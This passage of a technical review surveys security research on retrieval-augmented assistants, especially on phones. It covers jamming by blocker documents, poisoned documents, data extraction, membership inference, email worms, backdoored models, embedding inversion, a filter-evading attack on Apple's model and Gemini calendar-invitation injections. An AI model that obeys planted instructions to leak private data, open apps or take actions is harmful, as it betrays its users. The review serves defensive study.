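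An attacker might also want to stop an assistant from answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this jamming and gives the example of a restaurant owner who tries to keep an assistant from summarising bad reviews. The attacker plants one "blocker" document, and the system then replies that it lacks information or that answering would be unsafe. Unlike a false answer, a refusal contains no claim that a user can check against another source, and people are used to seeing refusals.

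The blocker document begins with the target question, as in PoisonedRAG. The rest starts as 50 meaningless tokens. A program tries replacements for one token at a time, resubmits the question, and keeps the change that brings the reply closest to a refusal. Shafran and colleagues tested 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They counted only questions that the system had answered before the attack. The blocker documents stopped 28% to 73% of those answers, depending on the model, the embedding model and the type of refusal.

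They compared this with two simpler kinds of blocker. A direct instruction to refuse worked in 5% to 90% of cases, since some models followed such instructions far more often than others. Texts by GPT-4 that merely described the facts as unclear or undisclosed worked less often, in 1% to 53% of cases, but they usually contained no instruction for a filter to detect.

The optimised blocker is poorly suited to a stranger attacking a phone. Building one document takes about 5,000 replies from the target system (32 variants per round for an average of 160 rounds), and the stranger can't see any of them. Building the document on a similar system instead doesn't work well either. When Shafran and colleagues moved blockers from one of the six models to another, at most 19% still worked, and often fewer than 10%.

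Models that scored higher on an established safety benchmark were more vulnerable to jamming. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark partly rewarding models for declining to answer, the behavior that the attack exploits.

### Where success falls

The model's own knowledge sometimes defeats the attack. Zou and colleagues describe a planted text which claimed that the acetate ion now had a different name. The text also mentioned the usual name, and GPT-3.5 answered with that one, even though every text in its context came from the attacker. In another case, GPT-4 named the right lyricist of a Christmas carol with the help of a single genuine passage. This protection is strongest for well-known facts. For personal questions, such as the traveller's departure time, the model has only the retrieved text to go by because it did not learn the answers in training.

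More elaborate pipelines lower the attack's success rate, but it remains high. Zou and colleagues repeated their attack on Self-RAG, in which the model learns to judge the passages it receives, and on CRAG, in which a separate small model rates them. An attacker without a copy of the embedding model still succeeded on 73% to 87% of questions with Self-RAG and 74% to 78% with CRAG. Both designs mainly check whether a passage is relevant, so a planted text about the right question can pass.

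The attack's success rate fell further when the target was an agent, a model that plans its own searches and can run several before it answers. The rate was 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. One likely reason is that the agent writes its own search phrases, so a planted text that repeats the user's question no longer matches the search exactly. Phone assistants that turn a request into a few search words may be partly protected in the same way.

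Gong and colleagues found that reranking, in which a second model reorders the first search results, slightly weakened attacks whose wording a program had tuned to a particular ranking model. It had less effect on the PoisonedRAG method, because the planted text includes a copy of the question, which scores well with almost any model that compares texts by meaning.

These rates are hard to compare across papers. A single PoisonedRAG text among five passages succeeded less often in the original tests than in those by Zhang and colleagues, who used different language models with questions from the same three sets. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 works on attacks, defences and evaluation, and called for standardised tests and more realistic targets. *SafeRAG* (2025), the first Chinese security benchmark for RAG, is a step towards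 a common test. It concentrates on planted data but covers only plain text, not the images or structured records that a phone also holds.

The newest language models in the PoisonedRAG, *Practical Poisoning Attacks*, *Topic-FlipRAG*, *UniC-RAG* and jamming experiments date from 2024, so none of these percentages was measured on a current assistant. Resistance to attack does not necessarily improve from one model to the next. Shafran and colleagues found Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters more vulnerable to transferred blockers than the version with 70 billion. When they built blockers directly against larger commercial models, they stopped three of ten answers from GPT-4o mini, three of ten from Gemini 1.5 Flash and one of ten from GPT-4o. Ten answers per model are too few to rank the models.

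### From public corpora to a phone

Zou and colleagues chose questions with short factual answers because software can score them. The traveller's question about baggage has such an answer, but a request to summarise the week's messages or suggest a reply to a friend does not. Neither the factual experiments nor the one on disputed topics measured how often a planted email would distort the response to such a request.

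Apart from the work on opinions, the experiments also mostly give the attacker the exact wording of the question. In some tests with reworded questions, the success rate of PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO fell from 91% to 79%, and that of the method by Geng and colleagues fell from 73% to 53%. On HotpotQA, the second method's success rate did not fall. But a language model wrote these rewordings and kept the meaning the same. An attacker who expects "What is the baggage rule?" may face "Can I bring my skis?", which a planted text about suitcases might not match.

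A mailbox also differs from Wikipedia in ways that could help either the attacker or the defender. It holds thousands of texts, perhaps only two or three of them about the traveller's flight, while the test corpora hold millions. With so few relevant emails, a planted one may need only a rough match to the query to enter the top-k, and it may appear there with only one genuine document about the flight.

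But an email has a sender and a date, which a model could use to prefer the airline's own message. The prompts in the PoisonedRAG and *UniC-RAG* experiments contained passages without these labels, so the experiments didn't test whether a model would do this. All of these experiments also put the planted texts straight into the corpus, so the texts never had to pass a spam filter.

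## Laboratory experiments on leakage of retrieved data

A planted document often enters a context that also holds private text. Leakage experiments measure how much of that text a system reveals, but papers often treat two different situations as one.

In the first, the attacker questions the assistant directly, for example by opening a clinic's app and trying to get other patients' records out of the replies. This threatens data that many people share, which usually sits in the cloud behind a mobile app. It hardly threatens the mailbox on a personal phone, because the owner asks the questions there, and a thief who can question the assistant on an unlocked phone can also read the mail directly.

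In the second, the attacker is the stranger who emails the traveller, and the person asking is the victim. A personal phone is an obvious target because it keeps one person's private text next to text from strangers. But the stranger never sees the assistant's reply, so even after getting it to repeat a booking number, they still need a way to receive that number.

### Drawing stored text out with questions

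Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, built two test systems, one that searched 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and one that searched 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. Each attacking question combined text to steer the search with a command telling the model to repeat what it had received. To find particular secrets, the researchers steered the search with the name of a disease or with words that usually come before a phone number. To collect whatever they could, they used random text from the web.

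The systems passed two documents to the model for each question. When the questions contained random text, 116 of 250 to the email system and 115 of 250 to the medical system made GPT-3.5 copy at least 20 tokens from the corpus. Questions about particular diseases made GPT-3.5 copy from 148 medical conversations. Another 250 questions, aimed at personal details in the emails, made a Llama model with 13 billion parameters output 256 phone numbers, email addresses and similar items.

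These figures measure how often a question caused a leak, not how much of the corpus leaked. At k = 2, 250 questions can retrieve at most 500 emails, or 0.1% of the collection. Raising k to 4 increased the number of documents retrieved but barely increased the number leaked. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a model told to repeat a long context copies only parts of one document.

Later attacks try to extract the whole corpus by basing each question on text already recovered. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data*, extracted 80% to 99.8% of the records behind a medical chatbot they had built. Their program chooses a target embedding and changes the words of the next question until the question's embedding is close to the target. This requires knowing which embedding model the chatbot uses. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction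 Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six attacks under the same conditions. The version of Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's attack that steers questions away from records already extracted reached much less of the corpus when the attacker's embedding model differed from the system's.

A newer method works without that knowledge. Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026), in *SNAPRAG*, start from a passage that the system has already given up and replace some of its tokens, using an embedding model of their own to measure how far the result has moved from the original. Small changes lead to related documents and larger ones to new parts of the corpus. The researchers tested five systems, each with a corpus of 1,000 documents, first without protection and then with a safety model that checked every question and reply:

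| Language model | Corpus | Questions | Recovered, no filter | Recovered, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Biomedical texts | 2,000 | 69.7% | 58.0% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | Wikipedia | 2,000 | 68.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Neural Bridge RAG dataset | 2,000 | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | COVID-19 research | 1,000 | 92.1% | 91.8% |
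| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Scientific papers | 1,000 | 96.9% | 96.3% |

A document counted as recovered if its ROUGE-L overlap with the attacker's copy exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, so the attacker's copy of a "recovered" document may have gaps. The filter blocked 1.2% to 40.8% of the questions, depending on the system.

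The small size of the corpora matters more than the gaps. At best, the attack extracted about one new document per question. At that rate, copying 200,000 medical conversations would take at least 200,000 questions, and a daily limit of a few hundred questions per account would make this very slow. An attacker who wanted only the records on one disease would need far fewer questions.

An attacker can also use ordinary-looking questions instead of commands. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that graphs the facts it has learned and looks for gaps. If the answers have revealed the fixes for two of a company's three known software faults, the program next asks about the third. Within 1,000 questions, it reached 66.8% of the documents on average, across four corpora and four language models.

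When Coşğun and colleagues ran the same program on their five systems, it reached 38% to 84% of the documents but recovered at most 1% of them under the ROUGE-L test. A document counts as reached if the system retrieved it while producing a useful answer, even if the answer didn't contain its text. The difference matters a lot to a publisher worried about copying, but it may matter little to a patient, because a paraphrase of a diagnosis still reveals it.

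Qi and colleagues measured retrieval and copying separately. On a Vietnamese medical corpus, the questions that retrieved more distinct results led the model to copy less of them. Questions made of random tokens, followed by a command to copy, led the model to reproduce practically all the retrieved text, but the search kept returning the same records, and only 7.5% of the results were distinct. With ordinary-looking questions, 24.2% of the results were distinct, but the answers shared only about 2% of their wording with them. The commercial models in the benchmark, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, copied more on command than the open models did, which Qi and colleagues attributed to better instruction-following.

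### Testing whether one document is in the corpus

A clinic's assistant that refused to repeat any letter might still reveal that it holds one about a certain patient. In experiments on this kind of membership inference, the attacker starts with more information than in the formal game of Arzanipour and colleagues, because the attacker already has the document's full text and builds the questions from it.

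The simplest method is to ask the system whether a given text is in its context. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) reports an average AUC of about 0.8 for this method when the attacker sees only the replies. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen document from the corpus scores higher than a randomly chosen document outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result depends heavily on the system, and *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2024) reports only 0.49 to 0.52 for the same test on systems using GPT-4o mini.

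Their own method, presented at a conference in 2025, turns the document into a fill-in-the-blanks exercise:

1. A program divides the document into M equal parts and hides one word in each. It uses a small language model to find the word that is hardest to guess from the text before it, such as the name of a drug.
2. The attacker submits the document with its blanks and asks the system to fill them in.
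3. If the original is in the corpus, the text with blanks is similar enough to retrieve it, and the model can copy the missing words. Otherwise the model has to guess.
4. The score is the number of correct words divided by M. If it exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the document is in the corpus.

Suppose a clinic's letter has ten blanks and the threshold is 0.5. If the system fills in eight correctly, the score is 0.8, so the attacker concludes that the clinic holds the letter. On the medical conversations, documents in the corpus scored about 0.9 on average and documents outside it about 0.2. The AUC was 0.86 to 0.90 across three corpora, and fell to between 0.68 and 0.75 when the program hid words at random.

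The method's accuracy of 81% to 85% is weaker than it seems. Liu and colleagues describe a test with equal numbers of documents from inside and outside the corpus, but their reported error rates fit a test in which about 80% came from inside. In such a test, always guessing that a document is in the corpus would be right about 80% of the time. The AUC doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the proportion of documents from inside the corpus.

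Text full of numbered blanks is also easy to spot. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that two detectors caught 93% and 97% of such questions. Their alternative asks 30 natural yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without the document. With n questions, the score is

S = (correct answers − λ × "I don't know" answers) / n

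where λ sets the penalty for an "I don't know", which is a strong sign that the document is missing. The AUC was 0.93 to 0.995, compared with 0.71 to 0.91 for the blanks on the same systems, and the detectors flagged at most 5% of the questions. The attack also worked on a model with two billion parameters, with an AUC of at least 0.95.

An attack with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. In one test by Naseh and colleagues, the attack had an AUC of 0.93 but caught only 29% of the documents present when it wrongly flagged 1% of absent ones. Suppose an insurer tested letters about 1,000 people against a clinic's assistant that held ten of those letters. The insurer would correctly identify about three and wrongly flag about ten. In their best test, the attack caught 91% at the same false-alarm rate, so the insurer would find about nine of the ten, again with about ten false alarms.

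*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cuts the number of questions to five by asking open-ended ones. A program splits each answer into claims and checks which follow from the document. The best AUC was 0.991. Nguyen and colleagues stress that the attacker must already have the document. The method therefore suits someone checking whether a service uses a leaked contract or a copyrighted article. It wouldn't work for the stranger who emails the traveller, because that stranger doesn't have the traveller's letters.

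### When the person asking is the victim

Cohen and colleagues also tested the second situation, using email assistants they had built and supplied with Enron mail. The attacker sends one email containing an instruction. Once an assistant retrieves that email, the instruction makes the model include confidential information about the user in its output, along with a copy of the instruction. When that output is sent as an email, it enters the recipient's corpus and the process can start again. The researchers call this a worm, after programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. They varied the opening words of the planted email, the embedding model, the number of documents in the context, the language model and the number of times the message was passed on.

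Their figure of 80% to 99.8% comes from the medical chatbot, where the attacker could keep asking questions and read every reply. It doesn't apply to this experiment, because the sender of a planted email has to wait for the user to ask something that retrieves it.

Other experiments measured parts of such an attack separately. Geng and colleagues found that models often obey planted instructions, and Zeng and colleagues found that they often copy private text when the user tells them to. Multiplying the two rates wouldn't give the success rate of a planted command to copy private text, because a model may respond differently to that command when it comes from the user.

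An attacker can also use a backdoor, a hidden behaviour built into a model during training and later set off with a chosen word or phrase. The survey by Xu and colleagues includes an attack in which a backdoored model leaks the texts it has retrieved. An attacker could type the trigger into a shared chatbot to steal its data, or plant it in an email to make another user's assistant leak that user's data. A filter that looks for instructions might miss the planted trigger, which need not be an instruction. But the attacker must first get the altered model into the product. That is more plausible for a small app whose developer downloaded a free model than for Siri or Gemini, whose makers train their own.

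### From the answer to the attacker

When the asker is the attacker, the answer itself delivers the stolen text, so experiments on shared corpora can treat copying as theft. With a planted document, theft takes four steps:

P(theft) = P(planted text retrieved) × P(private text in the same context) × P(model copies it) × P(copy reaches attacker)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four probabilities are 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The model then copies private text in 21% of cases, but the attacker receives it in 2.1%.

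The second factor limits what a single question can expose. When the traveller asks about baggage, the stranger's email may enter the context with the booking confirmation, but probably not with a letter from a clinic. If the system retrieves two documents (k = 2), only one can accompany the email. An assistant that plans its own searches could expose more if the planted text caused it to look for more documents.

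The last factor is zero if the assistant has no outgoing channel, the third part of the lethal trifecta. Even with such a channel, the copy must reach a place the attacker can see. The worm, for example, can send one user's secrets to a colleague unconnected to the attacker. Attacks on released assistants have shown that all four steps can succeed in practice.

The usual measures of copying are also poorly suited to phones. Zeng and colleagues counted 20 copied tokens as a leak, and Coşğun and colleagues required a large overlap with the whole document. A booking number is only a few characters long, so an answer that revealed one could count as safe under both rules. Zeng's rule would also count 20 tokens of an airline's standard footer as a leak, although they reveal nothing private. A test for phones would need to place specific secrets in the corpus and check whether each one reached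 an address the attacker controls.

### Recovering text from stored embeddings

Someone who obtains a copy of the index can attack it without querying the assistant. The index holds an embedding of each chunk, a list of 768 numbers that looks anonymous. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists embedding inversion, the reconstruction of the original text from these numbers, among the main threats to the retrieval step.

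An attacker can recover text from a stolen embedding, which is called inversion, by repeated guessing. The attacker converts a candidate text with the same embedding model, compares the result with the stolen embedding, and then repeatedly changes some words, keeping the changes that raise the similarity. Another way is to train a model on many pairs of texts and embeddings until it can produce the text directly. The program that Cohen and colleagues used to write questions similarly changes words until their embedding approaches a chosen target, but it needs only a close match, so a meaningless string of words will do. Inversion requires the right words, so it helps to consider only guesses that read like normal text.

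In the earlier three-number example, many different texts could share the embedding (3, 1, 0). With 768 numbers, a close match by coincidence is much less likely. If each number takes up four bytes, the embedding occupies 3,072 bytes, while a 256-token passage of English takes up only about 1,000. The embedding is therefore larger than the text, so its size is no reason to assume that details are lost. Some could still be lost, since an embedding model that captures meaning might preserve the fact that a passage confirms a flight but not the exact booking number.

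An attacker can learn about the stored text without reconstructing it, because the index is made for searching. Anyone with the embeddings and the right embedding model can convert a phrase such as "cancer treatment" into an embedding and check whether any stored embedding is close to it. App developers often use public embedding models, such as EmbeddingGemma, which an attacker can also download.

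On a phone, the index is usually stored near the texts it was made from, and a thief who can copy both doesn't need to reconstruct the texts from their embeddings. The danger arises when embeddings are sent elsewhere or kept without the texts. A backup might include an assistant's index but leave out the messages, or protect the messages with stronger encryption. An app might send embeddings to a server for searching because its developer assumes they reveal nothing. Palanisamy and colleagues count both indexes and embeddings among the places where a RAG system can leak sensitive information. A developer who treats embeddings as private text would encrypt them wherever the messages are encrypted, and would delete a message's embeddings along with the message. Otherwise, a traveller could delete the clinic's letter and still have a searchable trace of it in the next backup.

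## Tests of models and retrieval systems small enough for a phone

Most of the experiments on false answers and leaks used language models with at least 7 billion parameters, while a model that runs on a phone may have only 1 to 3 billion. Small models could be easier to mislead because they have weaker knowledge, but they are also worse at following instructions, so they may be less likely to follow planted ones.

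### An attack on Apple's on-device model

In April 2026, the organisation behind the RSAC security conference published an attack on the model that Apple builds into its phones and computers. The attack used nonsense-looking text to make the model carry out a task the attacker chose, and disguised the output to get it past Apple's filters. According to RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, it succeeded 76% of the time across 100 random prompts. In the published example, the model swore at the user.

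RSAC told Apple about the flaw on 15 October 2025, and Apple hardened its systems against the attack in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC saw no sign that anyone had used the attack against real users. It roughly estimated, from the number of reviews in Apple's app store, that between 100,000 and 1 million people had apps vulnerable to it.

The researchers sent crafted prompts directly to the model rather than planting a document for a search to find, so 76% is not the success rate of a planted email or web page. The figure is relevant only to the second factor in the formula for steering, the chance that the model obeys a text already in its context.

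Even so, the result suggests that hostile text could have steered this model after retrieval, because neither the model's training nor Apple's filters reliably stopped it. But the search might not have found such a text, because a nonsense string could weaken its match with the query, as stock phrases did in Yin and colleagues' product-search test. The software might also have split the string between two chunks.

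RSAC warned that an attacker might reach the health data or family videos held by an app that uses the model. This warning is based on what such apps can access, since the reported success rate measures control of the model's output, not data theft. The test also predates iOS 27 and the new Siri, so it doesn't show how well their models resist such attacks.

### Whether size explains the difference

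Models of similar size can differ a lot in how many attacks they block. In June 2025, the security company CyCraft tried 196 user prompts that attempted to override a developer's instructions. CyCraft's *A First Look* reports that a test version of Apple's model blocked 70.4% of them, Qwen3 4B blocked 69.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B blocked 55.1%. Apple's model therefore blocked about two more prompts than Qwen3 and 30 more than Llama, but its score includes prompts caught by a separate filter. Like RSAC, CyCraft tested typed prompts, not retrieved text.

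In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested planted instructions on five sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model and also found no steady rise or fall in attack success as size increased. The rate was 47.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 42.5% for a compressed 14-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, followed planted instructions in only 27.1% of cases. The researchers name the training recipe and the chat format as plausible causes.

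They also tested whether such models represent instructions and data differently. They wrote 1,440 prompts in which the same command was either a task to carry out or part of a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. They then used a simple classifier to predict the command's role from the model's internal numbers. It reached an AUC of 0.92 for both the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and the command's role. A classifier given only features such as length, punctuation and layout scored 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

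A model can therefore encode a sentence as mere data and still follow it as an instruction. When Yu and colleagues adjusted the internal numbers that carry this distinction, attack success in a controlled test fell from 46% to 26% for the 7-billion-parameter model, without harming its performance on ordinary tasks. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, which is closer to phone size, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

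*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of 19 models, from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B to GPT-5.4. The models worked as agents on a computer's command line and encountered planted instructions in files and program output. Attack success ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against models that scored higher on a general test of knowledge and reasoning (correlation −0.28), but with 19 models a correlation that weak could be chance. Attacks succeeded more often against models that normally took more steps to finish a task, so a weak model may sometimes look safe because it stops early. However, longer runs of the same model were no riskier than shorter ones.

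*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a 2026 public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. The report concludes that model family and training method mattered more than raw capability. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which a stranger sending an email can't do.

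Size may still matter for the smallest models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that small models followed instructions from real web pages in 8.0% of cases when they received the page as plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for other groups. Overall, these comparisons suggest that training matters more than size, but none fully separates their effects because models from different families differ in both.

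There is less evidence on false documents, and the PoisonedRAG experiments included no phone-sized model. A model's own knowledge occasionally defeated that attack, but small models have less knowledge. Without retrieved text, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model tested by Killingback and colleagues gave the exact answer to 14.2% of the questions in Natural Questions and 26.7% of those in TriviaQA, both sets of factual questions. A model with 135 million parameters scored 6.9% and 11.0%. Such models would probably seldom detect a false claim about a public fact. A large model's broader knowledge gives it no advantage on personal facts, such as the traveller's departure time.

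Phone makers also compress their models, often by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Yu and colleagues' comparison can't isolate its effect because their compressed model was also twice as large as the uncompressed one. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) compared models before and after quantization on writing code from reworded prompts, such as prompts translated into German and back. Its results challenge the assumption that compression always reduces quality, but it didn't test planted instructions.

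*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes another danger of compression, in which an attacker trains a model that behaves normally at full precision but inserts a chosen phrase into its answers once someone quantizes it. The attacker has to supply the model, so the risk falls mainly on developers who download free models for their apps. To learn whether compression makes planted documents more effective, researchers would need to test the same documents on the same model before and after quantization.

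### What a shorter context could do to an attack

Phones also need to keep the context short. *MobileRAG* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2025) describes a system that runs entirely on a Samsung Galaxy S24 with 8 GB of memory, of which the operating system leaves only 5 to 6 GB for apps. The system groups similar embeddings into clusters, keeps a small map of the clusters in memory, and loads a cluster from storage only when a question needs it.

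After the search, a step called selective content reduction shortens each retrieved document:

1. The software divides the document into overlapping windows of three sentences and scores each window against the question.
2. It keeps the best window and adds one sentence before and one after it, to preserve some context.
3. It puts the shortened documents in order of their best scores.

With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the system compared as follows with ordinary RAG on the same phone:

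| Question set | Tokens per document | Correct answers | Seconds until the answer starts | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 155 → 90 | 63.2% → 65.1% | 11.4 → 7.4 | 86 → 56 joules |
| HotpotQA | 309 → 287 | 32.8% → 33.2% | 22.1 → 18.8 | 166 → 142 joules |
| TriviaQA | 287 → 198 | 56.3% → 56.7% | 23.3 → 16.9 | 175 → 128 joules |

Token counts therefore fell by 42%, 7% and 31%. Across all their comparisons, Park and colleagues report memory savings of 10.7% to 54.5%. They tested no attacks, so the effect on a planted document can only be inferred.

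Suppose the airline's luggage page has ten sentences. The third gives the 23 kg allowance, and the eighth limits it to flights within Europe. If the best window covers sentences 2 to 4, the software keeps sentences 1 to 5, so the model never receives the eighth. If a planted email began with a false allowance and ended, several sentences later, with a request to answer in rhyme, the software would likewise keep the allowance and drop the request. If the request were right beside the allowance, the software would keep both.

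Trimming might remove some planted instructions by accident, but it should do little against false facts, because the sentence with the false fact often matches the question best. Trimming does stop a single long email from filling the context, since each document can contribute only about five sentences. The reordering could help the attacker, because a text that repeats the user's question would often get the highest score and come first.

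Killingback and colleagues go further and replace the text of each document altogether. Their model converts each passage of about 100 words into 16 or 32 lists of numbers in advance, then uses these lists instead of the words both to search and to answer. With 16 lists per passage, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model answered 36.1% of Natural Questions and 54.0% of TriviaQA correctly. The best conventional system, limited to 16 tokens of document text, answered 10.4% and 30.3%. To match the compressed version, it needed 224 tokens for Natural Questions and 128 for TriviaQA.

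On average, the compressed context was about a tenth as long as the text a conventional system needed for the same accuracy. The lists for 10,000 passages take up about 0.74 GB, half the space that separate lists for searching and answering would need. The researchers didn't test attacks either, but three features of the design could affect such attacks.

The system generally worked best when it passed only the top-ranked document to the model (k = 1). With this setting, a planted email would have to rank first to reach the model, but it would then be the model's only evidence. Setting k to 1 could also hinder data theft, because one search could not put both a planted email and a private message into the context. An assistant that ran several searches, or kept earlier results in the conversation, would lose this protection.

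The model reads each document as a compressed list of numbers between special markers, a different form from the user's question. In training, it saw these lists only as material to learn from or answer from. It might therefore be less likely to follow an instruction inside them, but only a test could show this. Software that scans the context for suspicious phrases would find only numbers in place of the documents, so it would have to check each text before compression.

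The design could make a stolen index more revealing, because the model is trained partly to reproduce a passage word for word from its lists of numbers. A thief with both the index and the model might recover much of the text without the repeated guessing that ordinary embeddings require. Later training for question answering may have weakened this ability, but the researchers didn't measure how much remained.

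### Text that an agent reads on the screen

Some phone assistants operate other apps by reading the screen and deciding what to tap. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) audited nine such agents: five research systems and four unnamed commercial products. Most of the paper's 11 attacks used tricks such as fake buttons. In the one attack that used outside text, an app displayed a misleading instruction over the screen while the agent worked on one of ten ordinary tasks.

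| Agent | Main way of reading the screen | Tasks diverted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | Screenshots | 10 |
| Mobile-Agent | Screenshots | 9 |
| Agent D | Screenshots | 8 |
| AppAgent | List of screen elements, some screenshots | 6 |
| AutoDroid | List of screen elements, some screenshots | 3 |
| DroidBot-GPT | List of screen elements, some screenshots | 2 |
| Agent D | List of screen elements | 0 |
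| Agents A, B and C | List of screen elements, fixed rules | 0 |

The five research systems all used GPT-4o to make decisions, so the audit doesn't test small models. It does show that the same model can be diverted in two tasks out of ten or in all ten, depending on the software around it.

The zeros may overstate how safe the agents are. The planted text was visible in a screenshot, but the researchers deliberately kept it out of Android's list of screen elements, such as buttons and text fields. An agent that relied on the list may never have received the instruction. Text in a genuine email would normally appear in both the screenshot and the list.

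The attacker in this audit also needed more access than someone who can only send the victim an email, because the victim had to install a malicious app and let it draw over other apps. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) assumes an attacker closer to that email sender. It tests six agents on instructions hidden in the content of real Android apps, while the user's request is harmless and the developer's instructions are unchanged.

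Wu and colleagues then modified Mobile-Agent-v2 without changing its model. They tied each action more closely to the elements on the screen, checked on-screen text more strictly against the user's request, and had the agent look at the screen again before acting. The planted text then diverted two of the ten tasks, down from all ten.

### What researchers have studied on phones

Research on the security of on-device models has mostly dealt with other problems. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed papers from 2019 to 2025 on models that run on phones and other small devices. They give the total as 71 papers, but their own selection contains 61, and the other ten appear to be earlier surveys. Of the 61, 17 present attacks and 44 present defences:

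| Aim of the attack | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mislead the model with altered inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Steal the model | 4 | 27 |
| Extract private data | 2 | 10 |
| Tamper with the model or its processing | 2 | 3 |
| Exploit the hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Drain the battery or overload the device | 1 | 0 |

The counts for defences add up to 43, one short of the total. Altering inputs is the attack most similar to planting documents. It is also the most studied attack in the review, but no paper in the review defends against it. Many of these attacks change the input to a classifier inside an app, such as one that recognises images, until it gives the wrong label.

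Many of the defences run all or part of a model in a protected area of the processor that other software can't read. This makes the model harder to copy and can also protect private text. For example, one of the five defences for language models scrambles the intermediate data a model keeps while it works, because a program that read these data could reconstruct the conversation. On a phone with RAG, these data would include traces of the retrieved emails. Scrambling the data would not stop the model from following instructions in those emails.

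The review may understate how much work exists on planted documents. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched for terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "model theft", but not for "prompt injection" or "retrieval". They also required phrases such as "on-device model" or "mobile AI", which would exclude most RAG experiments because those ran on ordinary computers.

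## Attacks demonstrated on released assistants

Since early 2025, security researchers have made several released assistants mislead their users or leak private data. Most of the experiments on false answers and leaks used systems that researchers had built themselves. Those systems lacked the filters, permission checks and confirmation prompts that a released assistant usually has, and that its maker can change without notice.

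In most of these cases the assistant fetched a list, such as the week's events or the latest payments, or opened a page the user had chosen, rather than ranking texts by similarity. P(retrieved) then depends mainly on whether the user asks for the list while the planted item is on it, so the attacker doesn't need to guess how the user will word a question.

### Calendar invitations to Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked three assistants that ran on Google's Gemini models: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. Nassi and Cohen are university researchers, and Yair works for the security company SafeBreach. They ran every test on their own accounts.

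The attacker could write the title of a calendar invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared file, and needed to know only the victim's email address. Most of the tests used invitations. A stranger's invitation doesn't always reach the calendar, because users can choose to have invitations added from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they reply. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep Google's default setting. They add that some likely attackers, such as a spouse or a former friend, are already known senders.

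Gemini works as a group of agents, each with access to one service, under a central model that plans the task. Google let only the central model start another agent, so that a compromised calendar agent could not turn on the heating. But when the user asked an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar that week, the calendar agent passed the events, including the planted title, to the central model, which could start any agent. Some of the actions happened only after the user's next reply, which could be as harmless as "thank you".

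The attacks made Google Assistant read abuse aloud. They made Gemini recommend a crowdfunding project, delete an event, turn on a boiler and the lights, and open the windows of an apartment. On Android phones, Gemini also opened other apps. It loaded a web page, which revealed the phone's rough location and started a download, and it opened Zoom, which streamed video of the user to the attacker's meeting. In two more tests, Gemini sent the titles of six meetings and the subject of an email to a server that logged them.

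The paper covers 14 threats and rates each one twice, the second time on the assumption that Google adopts a set of defences the researchers propose:

| Threats | Rating without the defences | Rating with them |
|---|---|---|
| Video streaming, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive content, boiler, lights, location | High | Low |
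| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The paper says 73% of the threats rate high to critical, but its own list gives ten of the 14 those ratings, which is 71%. Eleven out of 15 would give 73%, perhaps because the paper's table has separate entries for video streaming by invitation and by email. The paper also describes no separate test for three of the threats. For phishing, it argues that a spam link could just as well be a phishing link. For disinformation, it relies on another researcher's work, and it infers the worm threat from the theft of emails.

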